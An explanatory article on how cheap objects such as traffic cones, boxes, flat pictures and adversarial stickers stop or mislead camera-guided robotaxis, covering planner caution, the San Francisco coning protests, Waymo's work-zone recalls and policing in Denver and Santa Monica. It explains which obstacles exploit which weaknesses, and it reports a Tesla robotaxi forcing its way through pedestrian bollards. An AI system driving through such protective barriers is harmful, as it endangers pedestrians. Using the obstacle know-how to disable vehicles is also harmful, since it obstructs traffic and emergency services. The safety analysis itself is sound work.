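# Cheap physical obstacles and decoys that stop or mislead camera-guided robots

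## How a robot with cameras decides whether its way is clear

A camera-guided robot is a vehicle, delivery robot or drone that relies largely on camera images to decide where it can go, with or without other sensors. Driverless taxis (robotaxis) are the most familiar example. Ordinary objects such as traffic cones, cardboard boxes, flat pictures, mirrors and printed signs can stop such a robot or send it the wrong way. They cost a few dollars, and anyone can copy the trick without breaking into the robot's software. Whether an object works, and how to counter it, depends on how the robot uses camera images to decide whether to move.

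In the summer of 2023, two activists protesting against robotaxis put a traffic cone on the bonnet of an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco. The car's side lights began to flash and it stayed where it was. When the tactic works, the car doesn't move until somebody removes the cone, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, an NPR story. Cruise and Waymo, which ran most of the city's driverless cars, did not answer NPR's questions about why it worked. The exact cause in those cars therefore has to be inferred, but companies and outside researchers have described in some detail how such cars work.

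### From picture to motion

The classical design is a chain of separate programs, which Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, list as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception is the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects and free space. For a camera, this usually means a neural network that goes over each image and puts out a set of detections. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on perception, write the set as

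D = {(b, class, s)}

where b is a box around the object in the image, class is a label such as "pedestrian", and s is a confidence score. The image is flat, so the software also has to estimate how far off each object is; a camera-only car does this by combining several cameras' views into a plan of the ground around it. Prediction then forecasts where the moving objects will be over the next few seconds.

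The planner uses the perception software's output to decide whether to go, stop, turn or change lane. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes three layers in the planners of industry-grade systems. Route planning picks the roads. Behavioural planning makes high-level choices such as cruising, stopping or changing lane, and must account for traffic lights and other road users' actions. Local planning turns each choice into a trajectory, a line of points for the vehicle to follow, and the control software converts that line into steering, throttle and braking.

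Suppose the perception software in the San Francisco taxi correctly detected a cone directly in front of the car. The behavioural layer would look for a path that avoids the cone, but it would find none because the cone moves with the car. The car would stay put even though no component had failed. A person would see that the road is open and get out to lift the cone off. The software chain has no step for recognising that the road is open, and the car has no means of removing the cone.

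Errors also pass from one module to the next because, as Khan and colleagues point out, each module treats the previous one's output as correct. A planner with flawless rules will still brake for a nonexistent pedestrian if the detector reports one.

Newer systems separate these steps less sharply. In 2024 Tesla replaced its whole stack, from camera input to the controls, with a single neural network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. This approach is called end-to-end driving. Waymo also trains its software end to end but keeps distinct parts, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A fast component combines camera, lidar and radar data into objects. A vision-language model, which takes images and text together and answers in text, runs alongside it for rare scenes that call for interpretation. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle, where the car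 should turn round or take another route even if the lane beside the fire is physically clear. A third component uses the output of both to generate trajectories, and a separate validation layer checks them. Waymo adds in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that vision-language models only supply hints because they are too slow for real-time control and poor at spatial judgement.

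If a robot's software keeps an explicit list of objects, an engineer trying to work out why the robot stopped can check whether a cone was on the list. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* lists this kind of check among Waymo's reasons for keeping the parts of its software separate. When a single network handles both perception and planning, it is partly a matter of interpretation which of the two failed.

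### The safe stop and the call for help

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do. In remote assistance, human staff advise a robot that cannot decide how to proceed, but they do not steer it. Waymo tells its passengers that the car will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road when that is the safest course.

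Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the exchange as questions and answers. For example, when cones at roadworks are arranged unusually, the car sends the agent a question about which lane they are meant to close. The agent sees live video from the car and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, and can name a lane or propose a path. The car's software evaluates this advice and may reject it. The car may also stop regardless, and if it cannot get moving again, a roadside crew has to retrieve it manually.

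Wan and colleagues discuss a video of a Waymo car that was delayed for more than ten minutes by cones that did not block the road. The car called for remote help twice, but the help made matters worse, and a crew eventually drove out. The display inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspected the planner, though Waymo had published no official explanation.

Waymo's agents can also handle only a limited number of requests at once. In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43 cars. That is ample when requests are rare and scattered. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but so many sent confirmation requests at the same time that a backlog formed. Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously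 navigating the real world* (2025) that the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. That backlog formed without an attack, and the same thing would happen if many people obstructed many cars in one evening.

### What each sensor measures, and which robots carry it

A camera records colour and brightness at high resolution, so software can use it to read a sign or recognise a cone, but it does not measure distance directly. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses to produce a cloud of points in three dimensions. It works in the dark and measures shape precisely, but it does not record colour, so it cannot distinguish a red light from a green one. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. Wei, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors*, rate the three as follows.

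| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low | High | Medium |
| Colour | High | None | None |
| Performance in rain | Poor | Medium | High |
| Performance in fog | Poor | Poor | High |
| Performance at night | Medium | High | High |

Radar is the weakest of the three against many cheap objects, although it looks strong in this table. Metal strengthens a radar echo, but wood is virtually transparent to radar, as *AD²* (2026) notes, so a plank across the road may hardly register. Texas Instruments (2021), which makes radar chips, tested one in a short-range mode with a maximum range of 10 metres. With the sensor standing still, it detected a traffic cone straight ahead at 4 metres, a distance a car at 30 kilometres an hour covers in about half a second. Other radars have a longer range, but this test of one chip in one mode gives an idea of how faint a plastic cone's echo is.

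Radar also produces phantoms, obstacles perceived where nothing solid stands, even when nobody is trying to deceive the robot. A radio pulse that bounces off a flat surface on its way to or from a moving car can return as an echo from a place where there is no car, an effect that *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (2024) examines in detail. Driving software also often disregards stationary objects that radar detects, which can include boxes and cones, because bridges and other overhead structures would otherwise trigger the brakes. *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* (2021) gives this explanation and mentions two needless brakings in test drives by the company comma.ai, one for a plastic container and one for a metal plate.

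Sensor fusion means combining data from cameras, lidar and radar into one picture of the surroundings, in the hope that one sensor will detect what another misses. Waymo's robotaxis use this approach. The current version has 17-megapixel cameras, fewer than half as many as its predecessor, along with imaging radar and short-range lidars that accurately measure the distance to what the cameras see, according to Waymo (2026). Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone. Caixin's *特斯拉无人驾驶出租车投入小批量运营 技术路线之争再起* (2026) reported in September that the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, had entered small-scale service using only cameras for perception. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* puts the number of cameras at eight. Drones' sensors vary more. Khan and colleagues leave drones out of their survey because they often use simpler equipment, such as satellite positioning with motion sensors, or cameras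 that track only how the picture shifts.

Cost explains much of the split between Waymo and Tesla. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware on a Waymo costs about ten times as much as that on a comparable Tesla, and Tesla argues that cameras with enough training data can match the larger set of sensors. Waymo, in its *10 AI Lessons*, says its 200 million miles have settled the question against cameras alone, but its cars drove those miles with cameras, lidar and radar, and the company offers no comparison with a camera-only car on the same streets. More telling evidence comes from Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, who said in October 2026 that hard-to-see pets were limiting the company's robotaxi service at night. Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, points out that lidar and radar cope with exactly this problem, and that Tesla removed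 radar from its cars in 2021.

### Why a cautious robot is easy to stop

A robot on the street can misjudge whether its way is clear in two ways. In a false stop, it halts or gives up a manoeuvre when it could safely continue. In a missed obstacle, it continues despite a real obstacle in its path or a closed route. Making the robot more likely to brake tends to reduce missed obstacles but add false stops, and making it less likely to brake tends to do the opposite. To avoid this trade-off, the robot has to get better at telling the cases apart.

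How ready should it be? Let p be the probability that an obstacle is real, H the cost of hitting it and S the cost of a needless stop. Driving on costs p × H on average. Stopping costs (1 − p) × S, since the stop is needless only when nothing is there. The robot should therefore stop when

p × H > (1 − p) × S

which is the same as

p > S / (H + S).

Suppose, for illustration, that a collision costs $2,000,000 and a needless stop costs $20 in lost time and fares. The robot should then stop if the chance that the obstacle is real is at least 20 / 2,000,020, or about one in 100,000 (0.001%). Even a robot that is 99.9% sure its way is clear should stop, because the remaining 0.1% chance of an obstacle is 100 times that threshold.

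A fake pedestrian can therefore stop the robot by raising even a slight suspicion that a person is ahead. If the robot could be certain that the thing ahead was an empty box that would do $200 of damage, the threshold would rise to about 9%, and a doubtful glimpse of the box would no longer justify stopping. Better recognition thus helps a robot avoid needless stops as well as collisions. Real robots can also slow down and look again, an option the formula leaves out, which takes little time and usually resolves the doubt. Engineers build the same caution into planners that don't use the formula, through safety margins and rules about when to give way.

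The dollar figures are invented, but a crash does cost a company far more than a false stop. Wan and colleagues hypothesize that companies will set their planners to be as conservative as possible, because one fatal crash can bring lawsuits, ruin a reputation and close or force the sale of a business. They support this with videos of overly cautious robotaxis. Much of the harm from a false stop also falls on other people, so a company that counts only its own $20 will choose a lower threshold than the city would. KQED reported in 2023 that San Francisco's police and fire departments had counted 55 incidents in six months in which self-driving cars got in the way of rescue operations.

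Wan and colleagues call the resulting weakness semantic denial of service. An attacker makes a robot useless by exploiting its own cautious rules, without breaking its software or sensors. Their definition covers a car that gives up a necessary turn or lane change as well as one that stops permanently.

Making a robot less cautious to avoid false alarms can also delay its response to real obstacles. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman crossing a road on foot in Tempe, Arizona, according to the official accident report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression" to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms. It held back any planned braking for a full second while it alerted the human safety driver, which in effect raised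 the threshold for every obstacle, including real ones. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports that the car could still have braked to soften the impact when that second began, and that the driver braked only after the collision.

The formula protects only against obstacles that perception passes to the planner. If perception leaves an object off its list, the planner has no p to weigh against H, not even a small one, and treats the road as empty. A robot that stops for a harmless cone can therefore still drive into something solid.

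Sensor fusion shifts the balance between the two errors, stopping needlessly and missing a real object. A simple car might compare a list of objects from its camera with one from its lidar. With a stopping threshold of 0.001%, it stops even if an object appears on only one list. An attacker then has to fool only one sensor to halt the car, but both to hide a real object from it. Commercial software learns how to combine its sensors instead of following such a simple rule, and Khan and colleagues warn that the step that reconciles conflicting sensors can itself become the target.

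### Four kinds of cheap obstacle

Cheap obstacles differ in what they exploit. A barrier is a real object, such as a box or a plank, that blocks or narrows the way. It exploits the robot's body and safety margins, so it can work even if the robot perceives it perfectly. A person would shove the box aside or squeeze past, but the robot will do neither. Halting is the right decision if the box fills the lane, so a stop counts as false only when the box leaves enough room to pass.

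Drivers obey cones and signs because of what they mean. A cone is light and soft, so hitting one would do little harm, but it means the road beyond is closed, and driving past it could lead into a trench or a group of road workers. A robot therefore has to obey cones in general, even though it can't check who placed a particular one.

A decoy is an object or image that attacks the robot's perception, making it detect something that is not there or misjudge something that is. The simplest example is a picture of a person that the robot detects as a real pedestrian. With a threshold as low as the one above, even a poor picture can work.

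The remaining kind, a covering that hides a real object, is the most dangerous of the four because it makes the robot miss an obstacle. It is also harder to use successfully against a robot with several sensors, for the reason just given.

Decoys and coverings sometimes carry an adversarial pattern, a printed or painted design computed to make a recognition model give a wrong answer. A recognition model turns the pixels of an image into a score for each possible label. In training, engineers show it examples and adjust its internal numbers until the scores come out right. To make an adversarial pattern, an attacker keeps those numbers fixed and adjusts the pixels in many small steps, each of which lowers the right label's score or raises a wrong one's. The result may look like a smudge or a gaudy sticker to a person, because the model relies on regularities in the pixels that people do not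 use. Mao and Cao note in *Autonomous vehicles can be fooled to 'see' nonexistent obstacles* that stickers on a traffic sign can completely change how a camera system interprets it. But a pattern that works on a stored image may fail on the street, where it has to still work after printing, in changing light and from every angle at which a moving car sees it. Khan and colleagues list the shortage of real-world tests among the main gaps in this research. Computing a pattern also takes skill and usually access to the model or a similar one, neither of which is needed to put a cone on a car's bonnet.

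## Traffic cones: robotaxis that stop for them and robotaxis that drive past them

In 2023, Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars and for public transport, put cones on robotaxis in San Francisco. According to KQED, the group "coned" dozens of cars within a few months. The group started before the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo run their cars as taxis at all hours, and continued after the vote.

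The two members KQED's reporter watched wore masks and dark clothes. They ran into a busy street, set the cone on the bonnet, checked that nobody was inside the car and left on electric bicycles. That check is the only rule of conduct KQED mentions. An organiser said that a cone disabling a car backed by billions of dollars made "a funny image that could captivate people". The members insisted on anonymity because they were not sure the tactic was legal.

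A coned car might be out of service for only seconds if a passer-by removed the cone, but for much longer on an empty street. KQED gives no measured times. Waymo had about 100 cars on the road at once and Cruise up to 300, so coning one car barely reduced the service. Its main effects were publicity and any traffic delays the stopped car caused.

Cruise and Waymo responded to the general criticism by saying that their cars were far safer than human drivers and had covered millions of driverless miles without a death or life-threatening injury. Neither company explained why a cone disables a car, so outsiders can only suggest possible reasons.

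### Why a cone on the bonnet might stop a car

At least three mechanisms could make a car with a cone on its bonnet stop. First, the cone may block part of a sensor's view. A driverless car has to detect when dirt or damage blocks a camera or lidar, because its software could otherwise mistake the missing view for empty road. If the blocked part is large enough, stopping is the safe response. Second, the software may have a general rule against driving with something on the bodywork. An object on the bonnet can be a sign of a collision or of a person leaning on the car, so the software may treat any object there as a fault. Third, the software may recognise the cone and treat it as an obstacle directly ahead, as described in the previous section.

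Each of these mechanisms needs a different fix. Overlapping sensors could fill in for a partly covered camera. If a fault rule stops the car, remote staff would need a way to look at the object and clear the fault. If the planner treats the cone as an obstacle on the road, it would have to consider that the cone appeared suddenly and at a height where road crews don't place cones. Waymo and Cruise could identify the mechanism from a stopped car's logs.

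Ziwen Wan, lead researcher of the study that introduced semantic denial of service, repeated the study's point about over-cautious software to NPR in the story that KQED republished. But his research drew on open-source data, not specifically on Cruise's or Waymo's cars, so it does not support any one of the three mechanisms over the others.

It is also debatable whether a robotaxi is making a mistake when it stops because someone has put a cone on its bonnet. A person has just run up to the car, and the loose cone could slide off into traffic or hide a pedestrian from a sensor. A human driver would also stop, at least long enough to remove the cone. Remote assistance does not help much, since an agent can confirm that the object is a cone but cannot lift it.

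### A car held up by cones that did not block it

Cones can also immobilise a car by accident. In the older Waymo video mentioned in the previous section, cones that did not block the road held a car up for more than ten minutes.

The video is better evidence about the planner than the conings are, because the screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly. The software apparently misinterpreted the cones. A row of cones marks a boundary, and a driver has to work out which side is closed. If the software gives even a modest probability to the wrong side being closed, the low stopping threshold described earlier can keep the car stopped.

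Remote assistance is meant to resolve this kind of question, but here it made matters worse. The car's software has to fit an agent's advice into its own plan, and a move that begins well can leave the car in a more awkward place than before. *Waymo autonomous vehicles stuck san francisco dead end* (techyes, 2021) describes what is probably the same episode, although it does not mention cones. A driverless Waymo in Phoenix got stuck at an intersection, drove off when a recovery crew arrived and then blocked all three lanes of a highway. If both accounts describe the same event, the car was more likely to cause harm after it started moving again than while it stood still.

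### Thirteen drives into closed freeways

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars made the opposite error on a larger scale. The main account is *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form that Waymo filled in for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It lists 13 incidents on three days.

On 11 April, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed freeway ramp and into a planned work zone. On 19 April, the same thing happened five more times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes closed for construction. Each drove from an open lane between the cones that closed the lane next to it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the following day, and on 8 June its safety board decided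 on a recall.

A robotaxi recall usually means a software update, since the company owns the cars. This recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

The incidents came in bursts because cars with the same software are liable to misread the same layout of cones in the same way, one after another, until the company notices. Human drivers differ, so a tricky layout confuses only the occasional driver. The cars' uniformity also helps anyone who wants to stop robotaxis, because what works on one car will probably work on the next.

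The thirteen incidents cannot be turned into an error rate because the recall report does not give the number of closed ramps and coned-off lanes that Waymo's cars handled correctly over the same weeks.

### Misplaced priorities or failed recognition

Waymo told NHTSA about a defect that might lead its cars to enter a freeway work zone and drive there at speed, because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other dangers "and/or" did not recognise the zone. If the software did not recognise the zone, the failure was either in perception or in the step that infers a lane closure from a group of cones and signs. If it recognised the zone but gave something else higher priority, the planner failed.

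The chronology in NHTSA's report partly separates the two causes. For the Phoenix incidents, it lists only a failure to recognise the ramp closure signs and does not mention cones. For the seven Bay Area cars, it repeats both causes without giving the number of cars for each.

A passenger's account makes the priorities explanation plausible for at least one car. Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a ride on Highway 101 when his Waymo reached the roadworks. He remembers that the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then went through the cones and immediately sped up (Johns, 2026, *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*). He told The Washington Times (2026) that the trouble began near the merge because "the lanes were kind of all merging". Waymo did not name the "other freeway hazards" in the recall report, but vehicles converging from the side would fit that description. If the planner had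 to choose between squeezing in beside fast traffic and steering into an empty lane, it could have picked the empty lane, since the cones in front of it stood far enough apart for a car to pass.

People understand a line of cones as a barrier that also closes the spaces between the cones. Software that treats each cone as a separate obstacle can steer a car through those spaces without touching a cone. Slade rode in only one of the seven cars, and his recollection cannot show what the planner computed, but his account and Waymo's stated cause support each other.

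In a similar recall in May 2026, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars had detected the hazard, so the weakness was in their response. High speed may explain both recalls. A needless stop wastes a few minutes on a city street but can cause a rear-end collision on a freeway, so stopping on a freeway is justified only at a higher probability of danger. A company that sets its cars to stop when uncertain on Market Street may reasonably set them to keep moving on Highway 101, where they may then fail to stop for a real hazard.

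### What Waymo changed in June

In the first version of the recall, submitted to NHTSA on 17 June, Waymo promised only new operating procedures and better software for detecting and avoiding work zones. The amended version of 2 July is more specific, with measures that address different points at which the cars had failed.

Waymo improved its cars' recognition of freeway work zones and gave the zones higher priority relative to other hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be inside one, which limits the harm if the first two measures fail. Waymo improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles in work zones, a change that fits Slade's ride, during which a highway patrol car chased the robotaxi. The company also began to identify planned closures better in advance and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had strayed into one.

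Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished updating all its driverless cars by 29 June.

### The freeway ban of November 2026

After the repair, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes from 1 October to 6 November, and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo had updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the new recall report, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). In the three incidents after the update, the cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

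California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, gives a different date for an incident with three cars. It told the Associated Press that three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame on 5 November (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). There may have been two such groups within a week, or one of the dates may be wrong. If all three cars drove in on 5 November, they did so before the update, and the incident is not evidence that the update failed.

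On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department noted that restrictions and corrective measures had already followed the May incidents, and it will lift the ban only when Waymo demonstrates that new measures work. Waymo said the construction zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, while its cars continued to run on ordinary streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the areas where freeway rides had been available.

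Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering what appears to be its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of the month Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy for it, and the cars stay off freeways in the meantime. Wilkins quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. That phrase puts recognition first and omits rival hazards, which had figured prominently in June. Perhaps giving work zones higher priority solved part of the problem and left recognition as the main weakness, but the phrase is too short to establish that.

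The second recall concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The software has to keep following an instruction to wait even when a van blocks its view of the officer. Waymo had completed an update for this by 6 November.

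On the same day, a driverless Waymo on Interstate 280 met a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back traffic so that a crew can clear debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a video of the car edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating. The officers closed the gap, and the car settled back into the queue. The error resembles the one on Highway 101, although no cones were involved. In both places, a few objects with gaps between them marked a closure, and the car headed for one of the gaps.

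A completed software update is therefore weak evidence that a fault has been fixed. Claims Journal mentions a similar pattern with school buses, which drivers in the United States must not pass while the bus's red lights are flashing. NHTSA is investigating whether a late 2025 update failed to make Waymo's cars stop for school buses, because most of the violations happened after Waymo had reported that the fix was installed.

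### A Tesla that pushed its way out

Tesla's robotaxis rely on cameras alone. In August 2026, a passenger in Austin filmed a driverless Model Y turning right at a large intersection and driving into a corner area separated off for pedestrians by a row of posts. According to Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards*, the car stopped there for several seconds, then forced its way out between two of the posts, hitting them. TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* adds that the posts were plastic and that the car crept forward, backed up and crept forward again before driving through.

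The car made two separate errors. It first missed a long-standing closure when it turned into the corner; street photographs show the posts there in February 2024. It then drove through the posts. Its shuffling back and forth suggests that the software had registered them by then, so the second error looks more like a decision than a failure to detect them. The passenger's video cannot confirm this, because it does not show what the software detected or whether remote staff were involved in the manoeuvre.

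If the software did choose to drive through, a simple estimate of the damage would explain why, because a plastic post gives way and does little harm to a car. But that estimate ignores the post's purpose, which is to keep cars away from the place where people stand and wait. The same applies to a cone.

The Austin case also points to a risk in making robotaxis harder to trap. A car that pushes soft objects out of its way could escape a ring of cones, like the rings people have used to trap robotaxis in Denver, but it could also drive into a trench or into the pedestrians whom the posts protect.

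### An instruction that anyone can give

Traffic cones work because drivers obey them without checking who put them there. A stolen cone looks the same as one placed by a road worker. People cope with this because they can often guess a cone's purpose from its surroundings, and because few people put out false ones. If a driverless car stops for every cone, any passer-by can use one to close a road to it. Engineers can make the car ignore some cones so that it is harder to stop, but it may then drive into a real work zone.

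According to the recall reports, the Phoenix cars failed to recognise signs, and the Bay Area cars either failed to recognise a work zone or gave priority to avoiding something else. None of these failures involved treating real cones as fake, and nothing in the reports suggests that Waymo had made this trade-off by training its cars to give cones less weight after the San Francisco protests. The timing suggests a simpler explanation, that the cars were meeting large numbers of freeway closures for the first time. Waymo opened freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to its driverless service only in 2025, according to the Associated Press.

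The recalls show the consequences when a car gives cones too little weight, whatever the reason. Engineers who lowered the weight a planner gives cones to defeat pranksters would move it in the same direction as the June defect. Because real cones are so much more common than false ones, the engineers would need a very good way to tell the two apart.

Suppose that each of the roughly 400 robotaxis in San Francisco at night in 2023 passed ten sets of genuine cones per night, and that activists used cones to stop 50 cars over three months. The fleet would have passed 400 × 10 × 90 = 360,000 genuine sets in that time. Software that recognized all 50 false cones, but also dismissed one genuine set in a thousand as a prank, would have prevented 50 stops and driven past 360 real closures. Some of those closures would have had workers behind them.

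The trade-off is less severe for a cone on the bonnet, because road crews don't close streets by putting cones on cars. Software could learn to treat this arrangement as a prank and still respond to cones on the ground as before. The car would still have to wait for somebody to remove the cone, but it could call for help immediately instead of searching for a way around it. Pranks with cones on the road are harder to recognize, because a prankster can put the cones exactly where a worker would.

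Surroundings also help distinguish a real closure from a fake one. Slade remembered signs and lights as well as cones, and one person with a few stolen cones would struggle to imitate all of these on a freeway. Software that weighs these clues could obey cones strictly where many clues agree and refer a lone cone in an odd place to a remote agent. It could not ignore the lone cone, which may mark a fresh hole.

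Waymo's use of information about planned closures goes further, because a passer-by with a cone cannot easily forge that information. If a closure is listed, the car has good reason to treat the cones there as genuine, even when its cameras detect only a few of them. But the car should not ignore cones or officers just because a closure is unlisted. The officers on Interstate 280 were doing unscheduled work to clear debris, and a car that stopped only for listed closures would have driven into that debris.

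## Denver, Santa Monica and Philadelphia: what police, prosecutors and courts could do

Police can sometimes find out who put a cone in front of a robotaxi. If they and the courts could reliably stop the people responsible, companies would have less need to make their robots harder to fool. Cases from Denver, Santa Monica and Philadelphia only partly support the usual objection that enforcement can do little about acts that take seconds, cost a few dollars and leave no damage. In all three, finding the person was easy, and the difficulties came afterwards.

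### When a penalty deters

In the economic account of crime, which goes back to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker, people compare what they gain from an act with the punishment they can expect for it. The threat of punishment deters them when

q × F > G

where q is the chance of punishment, F is its size and G is the gain, with F and G both in dollars or some equivalent. The chance of punishment is itself a product:

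q = i × c × v

Here i is the chance that the police identify the person, c is the chance that prosecutors then bring a charge, and v is the chance that a court convicts.

Suppose stopping a robotaxi, as a prank or a protest, is worth $50 to somebody, and the fine is $500. If police identify one culprit in five, prosecutors charge half of those identified, and courts convict 80% of those charged, the probability of punishment is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.08. The expected punishment is $40, which is less than the gain, so the person goes ahead. A $700 fine would raise the expected punishment to $56, which is more than the gain. But if prosecutors never bring charges, the expected punishment is zero, even with a $7,000 fine.

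Few people make this calculation before running into the road with a cone, and a protester's gain is hard to express in dollars. The formula still helps explain why a penalty fails, because a low chance of identification needs a different remedy from a fine too small to deter people or an act that no law prohibits.

### Denver: a suspect on film and no charge

Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026, and by October a man was trapping its cars. According to the police report quoted in Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), he stopped in front of a Waymo, took traffic cones from the boot of his car and set them around the robotaxi "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". He also threw eggs at it, sometimes from his driver's seat, before driving off. He had a ponytail and a beard and drove a silver Toyota Corolla.

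Most accounts repeat Waymo's own count of 30 incidents. A company investigator reported seven of them to the police, whose October report links all seven to the same man.

The robotaxis probably made no mistake. The Corolla was a real barrier, and the cones blocked the way around it. A human driver could have got out and moved the cones, or driven over them once the man had left. Programming robotaxis to drive over cones would bring back the risk seen in Austin, when the Tesla pushed its way out between plastic posts.

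The man should not be hard to identify. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that the police have photographs and video of him, as well as the Corolla's registration, which leads to a company that leases cars to rideshare drivers. A leasing company normally knows who has its cars, though the police had not named him by late November. The lease may also help explain his motive. Tangermann (2026) suggests in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that a driver for Lyft, which competes with Waymo, might resent the driverless cars. This is still a guess, since the man has given no public explanation.

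The case stalled at the Denver district attorney's office. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," said Matt Jablow, a spokesman for the office. Prosecutors regarded the eggings as a civil matter for Waymo to take to court itself. But Jablow said his office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the City Attorney's Office to find a legal way to make the man stop. On 3 December, Stumpf reported that officials were still investigating.

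Waymo disagrees that there was no damage, because it had to take the cars out of service and pay to clean them. Stumpf writes that the company had to pay "up to $2,000 to clean the egged cars", whereas Tangermann gives roughly $2,000 in total. Both rely on the same report in The Denver Post, so one of them has probably paraphrased it loosely. The $2,000 is more likely a total than a maximum for each car, which would mean that 30 eggings could have cost as much as $60,000. Stumpf's phrase covers the egged cars together, and Slashdot also reports that Waymo spent about $2,000 on cleaning, with no permanent damage. That comes to about $67 for each of 30 incidents, or $286 if the sum covers only the seven that Waymo reported to the police. Neither figure appears to include the fares that the cars missed while they were being washed.

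Suing for such small sums is unattractive because a lawyer would soon cost Waymo more than the $2,000 it could recover. A court order telling the man to keep away from its cars would be worth more to the company than the money, because he could be punished for disobeying it whether or not an egg had damaged the paint.

Jablow's explanation also deals only with the eggs, not with the blocking. Colorado's criminal code makes it an offence to obstruct a street or other passageway by making it impassable or unreasonably inconvenient to use, even if nothing is damaged. Parking in front of a robotaxi and surrounding it with cones seems at least close to that description, although a prosecutor might doubt that holding up one car obstructs a street if other drivers can get past. The Denver case therefore shows that prosecutors saw no crime in these facts, but not that Colorado has no law that fits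 them.

The hesitation does not seem to come from hostility towards Waymo within the city's government either. The mayor, Mike Johnston, called the cars popular, efficient and affordable, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… God's work*. Waymo left it to officers to decide what enforcement was appropriate.

### Santa Monica: neighbours with a case of their own

In Santa Monica, California, Waymo's robotaxis charge around the clock at two lots on Broadway, which Waymo uses with the charging company Voltera. Neighbors complained that beeping and flashing lights kept them awake. Some began to block arriving cars by standing in their way and putting out cones and other obstructions, a practice known locally as "stacking the Waymos", according to The Independent's *Waymo sues Santa Monica for trying to stop it charging driverless cars*.

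Staff at the lots called the police several times, but the police made no arrests. Waymo then asked a court for a temporary restraining order against one resident who had repeatedly tried to block the cars, but did not get one. Breaching such an order would have been punishable even if nothing was broken, the same advantage noted for Denver.

Nobody was punished, although the residents could have been traced. They lived beside the site and came back to it, and Waymo identified one of them and took that person to court. It is not clear why the police were unwilling to act against them, but an officer who finds a few sleepless neighbours and some cones in a driveway can settle the matter for the night by asking them to move, and has little reason to arrest anybody.

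The city also sided with the residents, and in late 2025 it ordered Waymo and Voltera to stop working at the lots overnight. It called the noise and lights a public nuisance, which in law is an activity that unreasonably interferes with a community's comfort or health. Waymo sued the city in December, arguing that the lots were not a nuisance and that the city had approved the permits knowing the lots would run day and night. The company had also offered changes, including a software update to change the cars' route to the chargers. According to The Independent, the city had acknowledged in writing in September 2025 that noise complaints had subsided.

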